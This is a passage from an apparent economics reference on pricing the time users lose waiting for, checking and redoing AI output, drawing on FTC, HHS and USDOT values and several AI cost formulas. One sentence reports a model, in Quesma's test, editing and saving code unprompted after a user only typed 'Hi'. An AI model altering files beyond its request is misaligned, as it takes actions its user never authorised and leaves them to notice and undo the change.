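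A constant value leaves out how heavily the loss falls on any one person. It would be better to report long individual losses separately, or to value them at a higher rate where there is evidence for one, than to discard the short ones. How the loss is spread over time also matters for a single person. A user who loses a minute on each of sixty days probably suffers less than one who spends an hour stuck with a chatbot on one afternoon. But sixty one-minute interruptions to one day's work may be worse than the single hour.

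### From a ride to a chat session

None of these estimates comes from people using AI. The AI user most like a Lyft customer is someone who has to wait a few minutes for a chatbot or a slow model and can't do much else. Ten minutes of this waiting costs $3.23 at the Lyft value, and between $2.27 and $4.45 at the values for different hours of a weekday, all in 2015 dollars. These figures may be low for someone who must keep watching the screen, because many Lyft customers could read their email or get ready to leave while they waited. Goldszmidt and colleagues regard their estimate as a possible lower bound for less comfortable or productive waiting, and they note that it covers waits of minutes, not hours.

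Time spent checking is harder to price than time spent waiting. DeSerpa's reasoning implies that people would pay more to avoid an hour of dull checking than an hour of idle waiting, but a taxi study can't show how much more.

The method may fail when the person who loses the time isn't the customer. Weak complementarity holds for Lyft because a long wait affects only people who want the ride. It fails for Alice, who spent nearly a day documenting errors in product descriptions that Bob had generated. She never chose the AI system, so we can't infer the value of her lost time from her purchases. The same is true for recipients of workslop.

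Estimates also depend on who pays. Lyft's business customers were about a third less sensitive to price than other customers, presumably because an employer often covers the fare. Their estimated value of time was $24.42 an hour, compared with $19.22 for other customers, though the difference is far from certain. Employers also pay for many AI tools, so an employee's choice of an expensive, fast model may reveal little about what the employee would pay. If a subscription covers unlimited messages, another message costs nothing, so there is no price to compare with the wait.

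Some of METR's developers turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI, but that choice reflected effort as well as time. An AI provider could measure the value of time more directly by copying Lyft's design. It would randomly vary the price and expected delay of each answer, show users both before they sent a request, and see how large a discount makes up for another minute of waiting. Valuing the time users spend checking answers would take a longer experiment, because they first have to learn how long checking takes. Suppose users try answers with and without linked sources and find that the sources cut checking from five minutes to two. Someone who then pays 50 cents for the sources is paying $10 an hour for the time saved, but only if both versions are equally accurate and the sources don't help users catch more mistakes. Otherwise part of the 50 cents pays for fewer errors, and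 the experiment would have to vary the error rate separately to find out how much.

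## How government agencies price consumers' wasted time

Government agencies have to estimate what a planned rule will cost and save, and they can rarely run an experiment first. They usually multiply the hours they expect the rule to save by a standard hourly value of time, based on wages or on field studies like those of taxi riders. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this in detail for a rule on hidden fees.

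The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and covers tickets for live events and short stays in hotels and holiday lets. Sellers in these markets often advertised a low price and added compulsory fees just before payment. Now they must show the full price from the start. The FTC announced that this would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year, worth more than $11 billion over a decade. The published rule includes the full calculation.

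### From listings to hours

The FTC estimated how much time shoppers would save if sellers showed the full price upfront, using a market where they don't as its baseline. One think tank objected that an advert with hidden fees still leaves shoppers better off than no advert at all. The FTC replied that the right comparison is between hidden fees and full prices. Comparing prices is worth some effort, so the FTC counted as lost only the extra time people need to find out the real price.

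For tickets, the FTC started from an experiment by StubHub, a ticket resale site, which showed some customers the full price from the start and others the fees at the end. Of the customers who saw the full price from the start, 83% looked at only one listing, compared with 74% of the others, and they viewed 0.1525 fewer listings on average. Nobody had data on how long people spend on a listing, so the FTC used the countdown clocks on ticket sites, which give buyers five to ten minutes to complete a purchase. Multiplying those times by 0.1525 gives a saving of 0.76 to 1.53 minutes per purchase. Both figures may be too high, because a countdown is the most time a buyer can take.

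The number of purchases was also uncertain. Ticketmaster, the largest seller, reported 329 million tickets worldwide, of which the FTC attributed 192 million to the US. If Ticketmaster has 80% of the market, Americans buy 240 million tickets a year. If it has 24%, its share of the industry's revenue, they buy 801 million. To convert tickets into purchases, the FTC assumed people buy between 1.5 and 3 tickets at a time.

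No experiment had tested upfront prices for lodging, so the FTC assumed that guests would view 10.6% fewer listings, as StubHub's customers had, or about a quarter of a listing less per booking. The FTC estimated the time per listing at 9.48 minutes from the behaviour of Airbnb users, or 14.18 minutes from a model of hotel searches.

| | Tickets, low | Tickets, high | Lodging, low | Lodging, high |
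|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per purchase | 0.76 | 1.53 | 2.39 | 3.47 |
| Purchases a year (millions) | 80 | 534 | 684 | 684 |
| Hours saved a year (millions) | 1.0 | 13.6 | 27.2 | 39.6 |
| Value a year (millions) | $26 | $351 | $702 | $1,020 |
| Value over ten years at a 3% discount rate (billions) | $0.22 | $2.99 | $5.99 | $8.71 |

The low cases total 28.2 million hours a year and the high cases 53.2 million, the figure in the announcement.

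### Why an hour seems to be worth $21

Ten years at 53 million hours a year is 530 million hours. Dividing $11 billion by that gives about $21 an hour, but the FTC valued an hour at $25.81.

Most of the gap comes from discounting, which gives benefits less weight the later they arrive. At 3% a year, ten equal yearly benefits are worth as much as 8.53 of them today:

53.2 million hours × $25.81 × 8.53 ≈ $11.7 billion.

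Spread over 532 million hours, that is $22 an hour. Rounding $11.7 billion down to $11 billion removes the other dollar.

The announced figure of "more than $11 billion" combines the high case with the lower of the FTC's two discount rates. At the higher rate, 7%, the high case is worth $9.6 billion and the low case $5.1 billion. The announced figure is therefore close to the top of the range, although "more than" makes it sound like a minimum.

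The FTC valued consumers' time at $25.81 an hour, which is 82% of the 2023 mean hourly wage of $31.48 before tax. The 82% comes from a review of eleven studies by the economist Daniel Hamermesh. A law firm objected that a few very high earners pull up the mean, and that the median would be more accurate. The FTC answered that Hamermesh had converted the studies' dollar values into a percentage of the mean wage, so applying that percentage to the median would give a wrong number. The firm also pointed out that some people enjoy shopping or earn little, and the FTC replied that its figure is an average.

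### What the FTC didn't know

The high estimate for tickets is 13 times the low one because the FTC doubled the viewing time, more than tripled the number of tickets and halved the number of tickets per purchase. For lodging, the high estimate is only about 1.5 times the low one because the FTC used the same number of bookings and the same 10.6% reduction in both cases, and varied little except the minutes per listing. The narrower range therefore doesn't mean that the FTC knew more about hotels.

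Lodging makes up 74% of the hours in the high case and 96% in the low case, so most of the estimate depends on hotel guests reacting to upfront prices the same way concert ticket buyers do. The FTC acknowledged borrowing the percentage and argued that other methods would have given larger savings.

It also applied the saving to every booking, although an industry group said that only 6% of US hotels charge compulsory fees. It reasoned that travellers visit an average of 17 websites before booking and have to check for hidden fees even where there are none. However, it counted the saving on only one of those 17 websites. It put no value on reduced frustration, or on fewer people buying a more expensive seat than they would have chosen had they known the price.

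Another problem with the 14.18 minutes per listing is that nobody timed them. The hotel study estimated the cost of viewing a listing in dollars, at $6.10 after inflation. The FTC divided this by $25.81 an hour to get minutes, and later multiplied the minutes by the same rate to get dollars again. The value of time cancels out here, so a different value would have changed the number of hours but not the benefit in dollars. At $20 an hour, the high case for lodging would have been 51 million hours instead of 39.6 million. The $6.10 presumably also reflects how tedious searching is, and if so, converting all of it into minutes overstates the time.

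None of this matters much for the decision. The FTC calculated that complying with the rule would cost at most 33 cents a year per American adult, the value of 46 seconds of their time. In the low case, the rule saves the average adult about six and a half minutes a year, so its benefits would still exceed its costs if that estimate were eight times too high.

### Transport and health departments

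Other US agencies use different values. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives those of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). For unpaid time, HHS takes the median wage of $24.43 an hour and subtracts about 17% for tax, which leaves $20.27. In economic theory, this after-tax wage is the recommended value for people who can choose their hours. For paid time, the default is twice the pre-tax wage, or $48.86 an hour at the median, to cover benefits and overheads such as office space.

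After tax, HHS values an hour of unpaid time at 83% of the median wage, and the FTC values it at 82% of the mean. The percentages are almost the same, though for unrelated reasons, so the gap of more than $5 an hour between the two values comes almost entirely from the FTC's use of the mean wage instead of the median.

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) sets separate values for different kinds of travel. Its first guidance, from 1997, set each value as a percentage of hourly income that depended on the purpose, distance and means of travel, according to a later USDOT memo. The latest update came out in December 2025 (USDOT, 2026). Caltrans, California's transport department, lists the current federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for personal travel between cities. Time spent waiting for public transport counts double. California's own model values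 a public transport passenger's hour at $16.45, so a federal analysis values the same local bus trip at about a third more per hour than a state one.

The last column prices the 8 minutes that a user loses when the AI system fails at the 20-minute task.

| Agency and type of time | Basis | Value of an hour | 8 lost minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, shopping | 82% of mean wage before tax | $25.81 | $3.44 |
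| HHS, unpaid | median wage after tax | $20.27 | $2.70 |
| HHS, paid | twice the median wage before tax | $48.86 | $6.51 |
| USDOT, local personal travel | percentage of hourly income | $21.80 | $2.91 |
| USDOT, personal travel between cities | percentage of hourly income | $28.20 | $3.76 |
| USDOT, waiting on a local trip | twice the travel value | $43.60 | $5.81 |

The value of an hour depends more on the kind of time lost than on which agency sets the value. Agencies value ordinary unpaid time at about $20 to $28 an hour, and paid time and waiting at roughly twice that. BetterUp estimated the cost of workslop to employers using salaries alone, so applying HHS's default would double that estimate.

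HHS's values probably suit AI users best. According to research HHS commissioned, its rules mostly affect administrative work such as drafting reports and filling in forms. Checking a chatbot's draft is more like that work than like riding a bus. USDOT's doubling of the value of waiting time gives some support for valuing users' time more highly when they are blocked and waiting. But I wouldn't apply the full factor of two without evidence from AI users, because a bus stop can be cold and wet, while a person waiting for a chatbot is usually sitting indoors.

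### British surveys of consumer detriment

The FTC estimated the time that a rule would save, whereas British researchers have asked consumers about the time and money they lost to faulty products and poor services, which the researchers call consumer detriment. Oxford Economics' *Consumer detriment* (2016) added the money people lost to the value of the leisure time they gave up, and subtracted any compensation. The leisure time included hours lost to the problem itself, such as sitting on a delayed train, and hours spent trying to resolve it, such as queuing on the phone. The total was £22.9 billion, according to Citizens Advice's *Consumer detriment*.

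The latest official survey has a more detailed formula. Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, calculate the net loss from each problem as

(original cost + repair or replacement + other costs + time) − (refund or replacement received + remaining use value + other compensation).

Suppose a £60 kettle breaks on the first day. The buyer spends £5 on postage and two hours getting a full refund, and the shop adds a £10 voucher. At the survey's value of £15.76 an hour, the buyer's time is worth £31.52, so the net loss is 60 + 5 + 31.52 − 60 − 10 = £26.52. If time were left out, the calculation would show a £5 gain.

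The £15.76 figure is a weighted average for people with and without jobs. Addario and colleagues based it on a method from the UK tax authority, with a substitute wage for people who don't work. Unlike a method that uses only actual earnings, this approach gives a retired person's hour a value.

The survey covered 6,371 adults, and 72% of consumers had experienced at least one problem in the year to spring 2024. The estimated net loss for the whole country was £71.2 billion, with a confidence interval from £53.1 billion to £89.3 billion. This is about three times the 2016 estimate, but the methods differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2021 survey used almost the same formula, and the increase since then was not statistically significant after inflation.

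Adding up the time costs for each type of product gives about £21 billion, or 1.3 billion hours. With 295 million problems in the year, that is an average of about four and a half hours per problem. A minority of very bad cases pulls up such averages. The mean net loss, including time, was about £240, while the median was £32.

The share of the loss that comes from wasted time varies widely by product. For internet service, wasted time was valued at £2.3 billion, against a net loss of £3.0 billion. For buying and selling homes, it was about 6% of the net loss. A faulty AI subscription would probably resemble internet service, because the fee is small and easy to refund, while the wasted time is substantial and hard to compensate. A company that refunded a £20 monthly fee after wasting ten hours of a customer's time would have repaid only a small part of the loss.

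These totals may be inaccurate because people had to remember problems from up to a year earlier. To keep the questionnaire manageable, researchers also asked only about the most recent problem in each of up to three product categories and assumed that it was typical of the others. Some hours may be counted twice. If someone takes unpaid leave to wait for an engineer, the lost pay goes under other costs and the same hours may go under time.

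The survey values every hour at £15.76, however unpleasant it was. It reports distress separately, finding that 44% of problems left people feeling anxious, helpless, upset or misled to a great extent. This avoids counting annoyance as extra minutes, but it also means the £71.2 billion figure excludes annoyance.

### What an AI evaluator could copy

None of these agencies was pricing time lost to AI, but an evaluator could use much of the FTC's method. Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to add linked sources to its assistant's answers. The baseline is the same assistant without the links. A trial suggests that the links save users 1 to 3 minutes per check and that users catch just as many errors. Users check 20 to 50 million answers a year.

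| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per check | 1 | 3 |
| Answers checked a year (millions) | 20 | 50 |
| Hours saved a year | 333,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Value at $20.27 an hour (millions) | $6.8 | $50.7 |

The high estimate is more than seven times the low one, but the company may not need to narrow the range. If the links cost $2 million a year, they are worth the cost even at the low number of answers, as long as they save 18 seconds per check. If the company published the minutes, the number of answers and the value of an hour separately, readers could substitute their own figures. The company should measure the minutes with a clock, because deriving them from what users pay would repeat the FTC's circular calculation for hotels.

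AI evaluators would find the FTC's ten-year forecast harder to copy. Booking a hotel room will probably work much the same way in 2034, so the FTC could multiply one year's saving by ten before discounting. An AI company may replace its model within months, and the new model may make fewer errors or write longer answers that take more time to check. An evaluator would do better to report hours lost per thousand tasks for a named version, and measure again when the version changes.

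Counting transactions is also harder with AI. The FTC could estimate the number of hotel bookings from the industry's revenue and average room prices, and a booking is a clear unit. An AI task may span several conversations or share one with other tasks. The company can count messages in its logs, but it can't easily tell which answers people checked, including those they copied into a document and checked there. Outsiders usually don't even have the logs. Chatbot tasks also vary more than hotel bookings, from recipes to contracts, so an average number of minutes per answer would be of little use unless the evaluator first sorted the tasks by type.

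## Evaluations that charge AI systems for users' time

Most tests of AI models report how often a model is right, and some also report what it costs to use. Neither figure includes the user's time. If evaluators put a price on each minute, they can include the time users spend waiting, checking answers and redoing work in each model's total cost, and a different model may then rank first. Researchers have mostly started with waiting time, because computers record it automatically.

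### The price of latency

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, proposed a score in dollars for each query a model handles:

*r* = −(*C* + λ_L *L* + λ_E 1_E + λ_A 1_A)

- *C* is what the query costs to run.
- *L* is the latency, the time the model takes to respond, and λ_L is the price of latency, the money the user would pay to shorten the response by one second.
- 1_E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and λ_E is the price of error, the money the user would pay to avoid one wrong answer.
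- 1_A is 1 if the system declines to answer and 0 otherwise, and λ_A is the price of such an abstention.

At $1 a minute for latency and $5 for an error, a model that charges 10 cents and takes a minute scores −$1.10 when it is right and −$6.10 when it is wrong. The best model is the one with the highest average score. A slow, accurate model therefore beats a fast, careless one when the price of error is higher than

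(extra charge + λ_L × extra latency) / reduction in error rate.

Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models got 3% to 6% of the questions wrong, compared with 22% to 31% for the other three, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

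According to the paper's introduction, reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than $0.01 if waiting is free, or more than $10 if waiting costs $10 a minute. The detailed results put these thresholds higher, at $0.14 to $0.20 if waiting is free and $100 if it costs $10 a minute. When waiting had a cost, the test raised the price of an error in tenfold steps, so that threshold is known only to within a factor of ten. Both sets of figures show that the threshold rises when waiting costs money, but neither set is precise.

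Ten dollars a minute is $600 an hour, about 30 times what the US health department assumes for unpaid time ($20.27 an hour, or 34 cents a minute). Suppose a reasoning model costs 3 cents more per question than a faster model, takes a minute longer and has an error rate 21 percentage points lower. At $10 a minute, it is the better choice only if an error costs more than about $48. At 34 cents a minute, the threshold is $1.75, so the slower model is worth using if a wrong answer wastes more than about five minutes. The six models are out of date and their thresholds don't apply to current models, but the formula can still be used.

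The price of abstention matters because when a system abstains from a task it can't do, the user doesn't have to check an output. In the 20-minute task from the start of this reference, a bad output takes the user 20 minutes longer than a good one, because the user has to redo the work. An abstention takes 15 minutes longer than a good output, since there is nothing to check. At the health department's value of time, the price of error is $6.76 and the price of abstention is $5.07.

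Charging for waiting time also changes how models should be combined. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the query to a large one only if its confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson found that when waiting was free, sending every query to the large model was generally better once an error cost more than 10 cents. When waiting cost 50 cents a minute, that threshold rose to $10, because a cascade answers most queries quickly. One cascade outperformed the large model alone over nearly the whole range of prices, because its small model was unusually good at detecting its own mistakes.

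### Whose waiting has a price?

Zellinger and Thomson define the "user" as the organisation that deploys the AI system. If the organisation's own staff use the system, the organisation pays for the time they spend waiting, and the score works well. But a company that deploys a chatbot for its customers loses money from their waiting only if they leave or complain.

Zellinger and Thomson price a medical diagnostic error at $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which they estimate at 1 in 1,500. A patient who loses a month to the wrong treatment but never sues adds nothing to this figure. By the same method, an online shop would put a high price on a tenth of a second's delay, because impatient shoppers go elsewhere, while a company whose customers can't easily leave would put a low price on an hour's delay.

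An evaluator who wants to measure how much the chatbot harms customers can keep the formula but use the customers' prices instead of the company's. The company could still calculate its own score separately.

### When waiting costs more than the model

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, priced waiting for eight newer models, including some that worked as coding agents. Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how much computation they spend on a task. To compare settings, Sun and colleagues calculated the full cost as

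C_full = C_API + *w* × N_out / (3600 × *r*ₘ)

C_API is the provider's charge. N_out is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model generates, including reasoning the user never sees. Dividing N_out by *r*ₘ, the model's speed in tokens per second, gives the waiting time in seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to hours. The hourly value *w* is $33.54, the mean US wage.

The clearest example comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. Sun and colleagues looked only at problems that the model GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not improve the success rate. The average charge was $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at the highest effort tested. Including the user's waiting time, about six minutes valued at $3.38, raised the charge at the highest effort to $4.62.

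Across the agent tests, waiting made up roughly 58% to 98% of the full cost. In a repeat using published runs on another set of software problems, it made up 48% to 95%. Waiting's large share of the cost doesn't depend much on the exact wage. If the six minutes spent waiting for GPT-5.6-sol are valued at $20.27 an hour, the full cost is about $3.28, and waiting is still 62% of it.

The waiting times are calculated from the amount of text, so they leave out queues at the provider and the time an agent spends running tests or other programs. A user who waited through these delays would lose more time than the formula counts.

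### Starting cheap and escalating

Sun and colleagues also tested a simple policy they call laddering. The model first tries each task at its lowest effort. If an outside check finds that it failed, it starts again at the highest effort, and the cost includes both attempts. The table compares this cost with that of always using the highest effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Change in API charges | Change in full cost |
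|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

If only charges count, laddering makes the median model about 2% more expensive. If the user's waiting time also counts, laddering makes it 11.6% cheaper, or 11.5% cheaper if the user is a software developer on $71.20 an hour. But laddering still makes three models more expensive, and counting waiting time shrinks its saving for Kimi K3.

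Laddering solved more tasks than the highest effort alone for all eight models, partly because it gets a second attempt. In a comparison using the published runs, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76.8% of tasks with laddering, at $3.80 each in charges, and 79.9% with up to two attempts at very high effort, at $6.04 each.

The larger limitation is that Sun and colleagues rely on the benchmarks' automatic tests to decide whether a task is done, and charge nothing for running them. When no such test exists, the user has to check the result, and check again after every escalation.

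### Is the user really stuck waiting?

Sun and colleagues assume in their formula that the user can do nothing else while the model works. They acknowledge that people often do other things while they wait, and several recent studies give an idea of how often.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Most users therefore didn't, but someone running a single agent may still answer email while it works, which the data wouldn't show.

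People used to running AI sessions in parallel fill much more of their waiting time. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers for *ParallelPilot*, all recruited for their experience with parallel sessions. The participants estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time running several AI sessions at once and 48.6% running one. Many had started running parallel sessions because they disliked waiting. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI has let developers do, one participant described leaving an agent to work during meetings and reviewing the results afterwards.

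But people can still lose time when they fill a wait with other work. Long and colleagues' participants failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. One said that running five or six sessions meant answering questions almost constantly. When Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a tool for planning and monitoring parallel sessions, the developers completed tasks 63% faster, so poor coordination had probably been wasting much of their time. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) also found that experienced developers supervised their agents closely and gave them only a few tasks at a time.

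All these studies are about people who use agents, mostly programmers. A customer waiting for a chatbot to find a booking has no second task to give it, and may be disconnected for leaving the chat. Treating the whole wait as lost is reasonable for that customer, but probably a large overestimate for a developer with several agents running. An evaluator should therefore multiply the waiting time by the share that users actually lose, measured separately for each group of users.

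### Adding review and redo

A score that prices only waiting time can miss most of the harm. Quesma's small test of 14 models is an extreme example. Quesma placed each model in a folder of code, typed only "Hi", and priced the wait at 1.6 cents a second. Claude Sonnet 5 took 49 seconds on average, at a total cost of $0.84, including less than 6 cents for the model itself. In one run it also edited the code and saved the change without being asked. Quesma's total includes the wait but not the time somebody would need to notice and undo the change.

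OpenAI's time calculation in *GDPval* does include checking and redoing. If the model works for *M* minutes, the expert's review takes *R* minutes and a full redo takes *H* minutes, then

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *w* is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which gives the speedup of 1.12 mentioned earlier. The average saves 44 minutes per task, but 61% of tasks take almost two hours longer than they would have without AI. The gross loss is therefore about 69 minutes per task.

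OpenAI also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough. If every attempt has the same chance *w* of success, the expected number of attempts is 1/*w*, and the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. With GPT-5, this takes about 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, it takes about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as an expert working alone. Retrying is faster than doing the task by hand when *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, about 28% here.

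There are two reasons to think these speedups are too high. First, a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, because some tasks are beyond its ability. An expert who keeps retrying those tasks would lose far more time than the formula predicts. Second, the published speedups can be reproduced from the averages alone, which treats success as unrelated to task length, but the models won most often on short tasks. Suppose one task takes 2 hours and another takes 10, and the model succeeds only on the short one. The expert then redoes 10 hours of work across two tasks, or 5 hours per task, but multiplying the 50% failure rate by the average length gives only 3.

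Other features of the calculation make the models look worse. It doesn't account for experts improving their prompts after a failure or getting quicker at reviewing. The 109 minutes also comes from graders comparing at least two pieces of work, so checking one may take less time. But OpenAI left out the harm from disastrous mistakes that nobody catches, which would count against the models.

*ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of software agents, replaces the full redo with a measured repair time. It multiplies the number of review points by the length of each review, adds the chance of rejection times the repair time, and multiplies the total by the reviewer's hourly cost. Suppose an agent stops for approval three times, each review takes 4 minutes, and a quarter of its outputs need 30 minutes of repair. The reviewer then spends an average of 19.5 minutes per task. This method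 needs more data than GDPval's, but it can help developers decide whether to reduce errors or shorten reviews.

### The futzing fraction

*The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a blog post by the programmer Glyph, puts all of these parts into one ratio:

*FF* = (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*)

*W* is the time needed to write a prompt, *I* the time the model takes to respond, *C* the time spent checking, and *E* the price of one response converted into time. *P* is the chance that a response is good enough to finish the task, and *H* is the time the task takes a person without AI. A result above 1 means that using the AI takes more time than it saves, with the price counted as time.

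In Glyph's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with AI takes 11 minutes (5 to prompt, 1 to run and 5 to check). If the second attempt usually works, *P* is 1/2 and the fraction is 0.49, so the task takes about half as long as it would by hand. With four attempts the fraction is 0.98, and with five it is 1.22, which means using AI takes longer than doing the task by hand.

The fraction is the inverse of GDPval's retry calculation, with prompting and the price of the model added. GPT-5's speedup of 1.39 corresponds to a fraction of 0.72. The fraction therefore has the same weakness if some tasks fail every time, and it doesn't allow for a sensible user who gives up after two tries. Glyph also assumes that the user can do nothing else while the model responds, but this makes little difference because the response takes only 1 minute out of 11.

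Glyph's most useful warning is that people will probably underestimate checking time and overestimate the success rate, because they remember the one prompt that saved four hours better than the many that wasted ten minutes. Glyph offers no experimental evidence for this, but it fits METR's finding that developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Glyph also counts colleagues' time as part of *C*. If a junior developer acts on a wrong answer and a senior one has to sort it out, every minute they spend on it together counts twice.

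### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a much simpler measure, the expected amount of money it takes to get one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability of success

A model that charges 10 cents per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. Erol and colleagues compare this with the cost of paying a human expert to solve the same problem. They put a price on human time only when a person does the task instead of the model. They acknowledge that their main results leave out the time a person spends waiting for the model and checking its answers.

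Evaluations that treat checking as free make careless models look too good. Erol and colleagues demonstrate this with a small model that picks answers at random. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it cost about $0.0002 per correct answer, while the best result from a model that wasn't guessing was $8.07. If someone paid $20.27 an hour spent 5 minutes checking each answer, checking the four guesses needed on average to get one right would cost $6.76. For a model that was right 80% of the time, checking would cost $2.11 per correct answer.

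Zellinger and Thomson object that dividing by the success rate assumes that retries on the same question are independent. GDPval's retries have the same problem, but it matters less here if cost-of-pass is used only to compare models on average. Leaving out time is a more serious problem, and it grows as models get cheaper. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving difficult mathematical problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The time a person takes to check a solution doesn't fall nearly as fast.

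The cost-of-pass formula can include other costs. An evaluator can count the minutes a user spends waiting and checking for each attempt, multiply them by a price per minute, and add the result to the numerator. Cost-of-pass then becomes similar to the futzing fraction, but measured in dollars.

### Choosing between two models

Comparing two models on the 20-minute task shows how much these choices matter. Model A costs $0.05, takes 1 minute to respond and fails 30% of the time. Model B costs $1.00, takes 6 minutes and fails 10% of the time. Everything else is as before, including the full redo after a failure.

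| Average minutes per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting | 1 | 6 |
| Checking | 5 | 5 |
| Redoing | 6 | 2 |
| Total if all waiting is lost | 14 | 15 |
| Total if no waiting is lost | 13 | 9 |

By cost-of-pass, A is far better, at 7 cents per success against $1.11 for B. A is also better for a user who is stuck waiting, since it is faster overall and cheaper. But if the user can do something equally valuable during the wait, B saves 4 minutes for an extra 95 cents, so it is the better choice for anyone whose time is worth more than $14.25 an hour.

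Most users will be somewhere in between. If a share *k* of the waiting is lost, B saves 4 − 5*k* minutes and becomes worthwhile once the user's time is worth $57/(4 − 5*k*) an hour.

| Share of waiting lost | B is better if an hour is worth more than |
|---|---|
| None | $14.25 |
| 25% | $20.73 |
| 50% | $38.00 |
| 75% | $228.00 |
| 80% or more | never |

At $20.27 an hour, B is better if the user loses less than about 24% of the waiting time, and A is better above that. At $48.86, the health department's default for paid time, the threshold is about 57%. For these two models, an evaluator would learn more from finding out what users do while they wait than from refining the value of an hour.

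The shares may also differ between the models. A one-minute wait is probably too short to use, while a user might work on something else for B's six minutes and then need 2 minutes to get back into the task. A then takes 14 minutes of the user's time and B takes 11, so B is worth its price if that time is worth more than $19 an hour.

A user could also adopt Sun and colleagues' laddering, trying A first and B only when A's output fails the check. Suppose B succeeds at everything A can do. Laddering then costs $0.35 on average and takes 13.3 minutes if the user is stuck waiting, which is less time than either model takes alone. But it saves only 0.7 minutes compared with A, so the extra 30 cents is worthwhile only if the user's time is worth more than about $26 an hour. When waiting is free, laddering takes 10.5 minutes and is the best choice for people whose time is worth between $7.20 and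 $26 an hour, while A is better below that range and B above it.

### What a score should report

A single number can't show how users spent their time, so a score should come with the minutes for each part of the task, from prompting the system to redoing its work. Readers can then apply their own prices to those minutes. A call centre would count all the time its customers spend waiting, while a programmer who has other work to do during the wait would count only some of it. The breakdown also makes it harder to improve a score by moving time from one part of the task to another, such as by giving faster answers that take longer to check. That would matter even more if an AI developer trained a model on the score.

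Evaluations should use a range of values for an hour of a user's time. Zellinger and Thomson recommend showing which model is best at many different prices, and they found that the best model often stays the same over a wide range. In those cases, nobody needs to agree on what an hour is worth. If the best model does change, as with models A and B, the report should give the hourly value at which it changes.

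The score should also show how unevenly the losses are distributed. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how researchers build and test agents, recommends reporting both the median response time and the 95th percentile, the time only the slowest 5% of runs exceed. Reporting both is good practice, but response time is the wrong quantity for users because the longest delays often come after the response, when they find out it is wrong. For example, Model A always responds in a minute, whether or not its user then has to redo the task.

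Compared with working without AI, and counting all waiting as lost time, A wastes 8 minutes for 30% of its users and B wastes 13 minutes for 10%. The gross loss is 2.4 minutes per task for A and 1.3 for B, although A has the better net average. At the same price, B would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a lost minute is at least about 1.9 times as bad as a saved minute is good.

Uneven task times also delay other people. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that has to review AI output and redo what fails, and finds that the wait for new work depends on both the average time per task and how much that time varies. Suppose one person uses model A to handle requests that arrive at random, three an hour on average. By the standard formula for such a queue, a request waits about 23 minutes before the person starts on it. If every task took exactly 14 minutes, which is the same average,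 the wait would be about 16 minutes. An evaluation that reported only the average would miss those 7 extra minutes per request, which fall on people who may never have used the AI system.

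## Reward functions and interaction rules that count users' time

An evaluation assigns a value to users' time after a system has finished its work. A system can also use that value while it works, by following a rule about when to interrupt its user. Or a developer can include the value in the reward function, which computes the score a model is trained to increase.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

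Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), set out such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut read each email its user opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted an appointment. It then filled one in, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility. For filling one in, the expected utility is

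*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted),

where *u* is the value of each outcome to the user. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form.

Horvitz put utilities on a scale from zero to one, but seconds lost work just as well. In this made-up case, the user takes 10 seconds to check an appointment that LookOut has filled in, 40 to remove an unwanted one, 5 to answer a question and 60 to make an appointment by hand.

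| LookOut's choice | Seconds lost if wanted | Seconds lost if unwanted | Expected seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 10 | 40 | 40 − 30*p* |
| Ask first | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10*p* |
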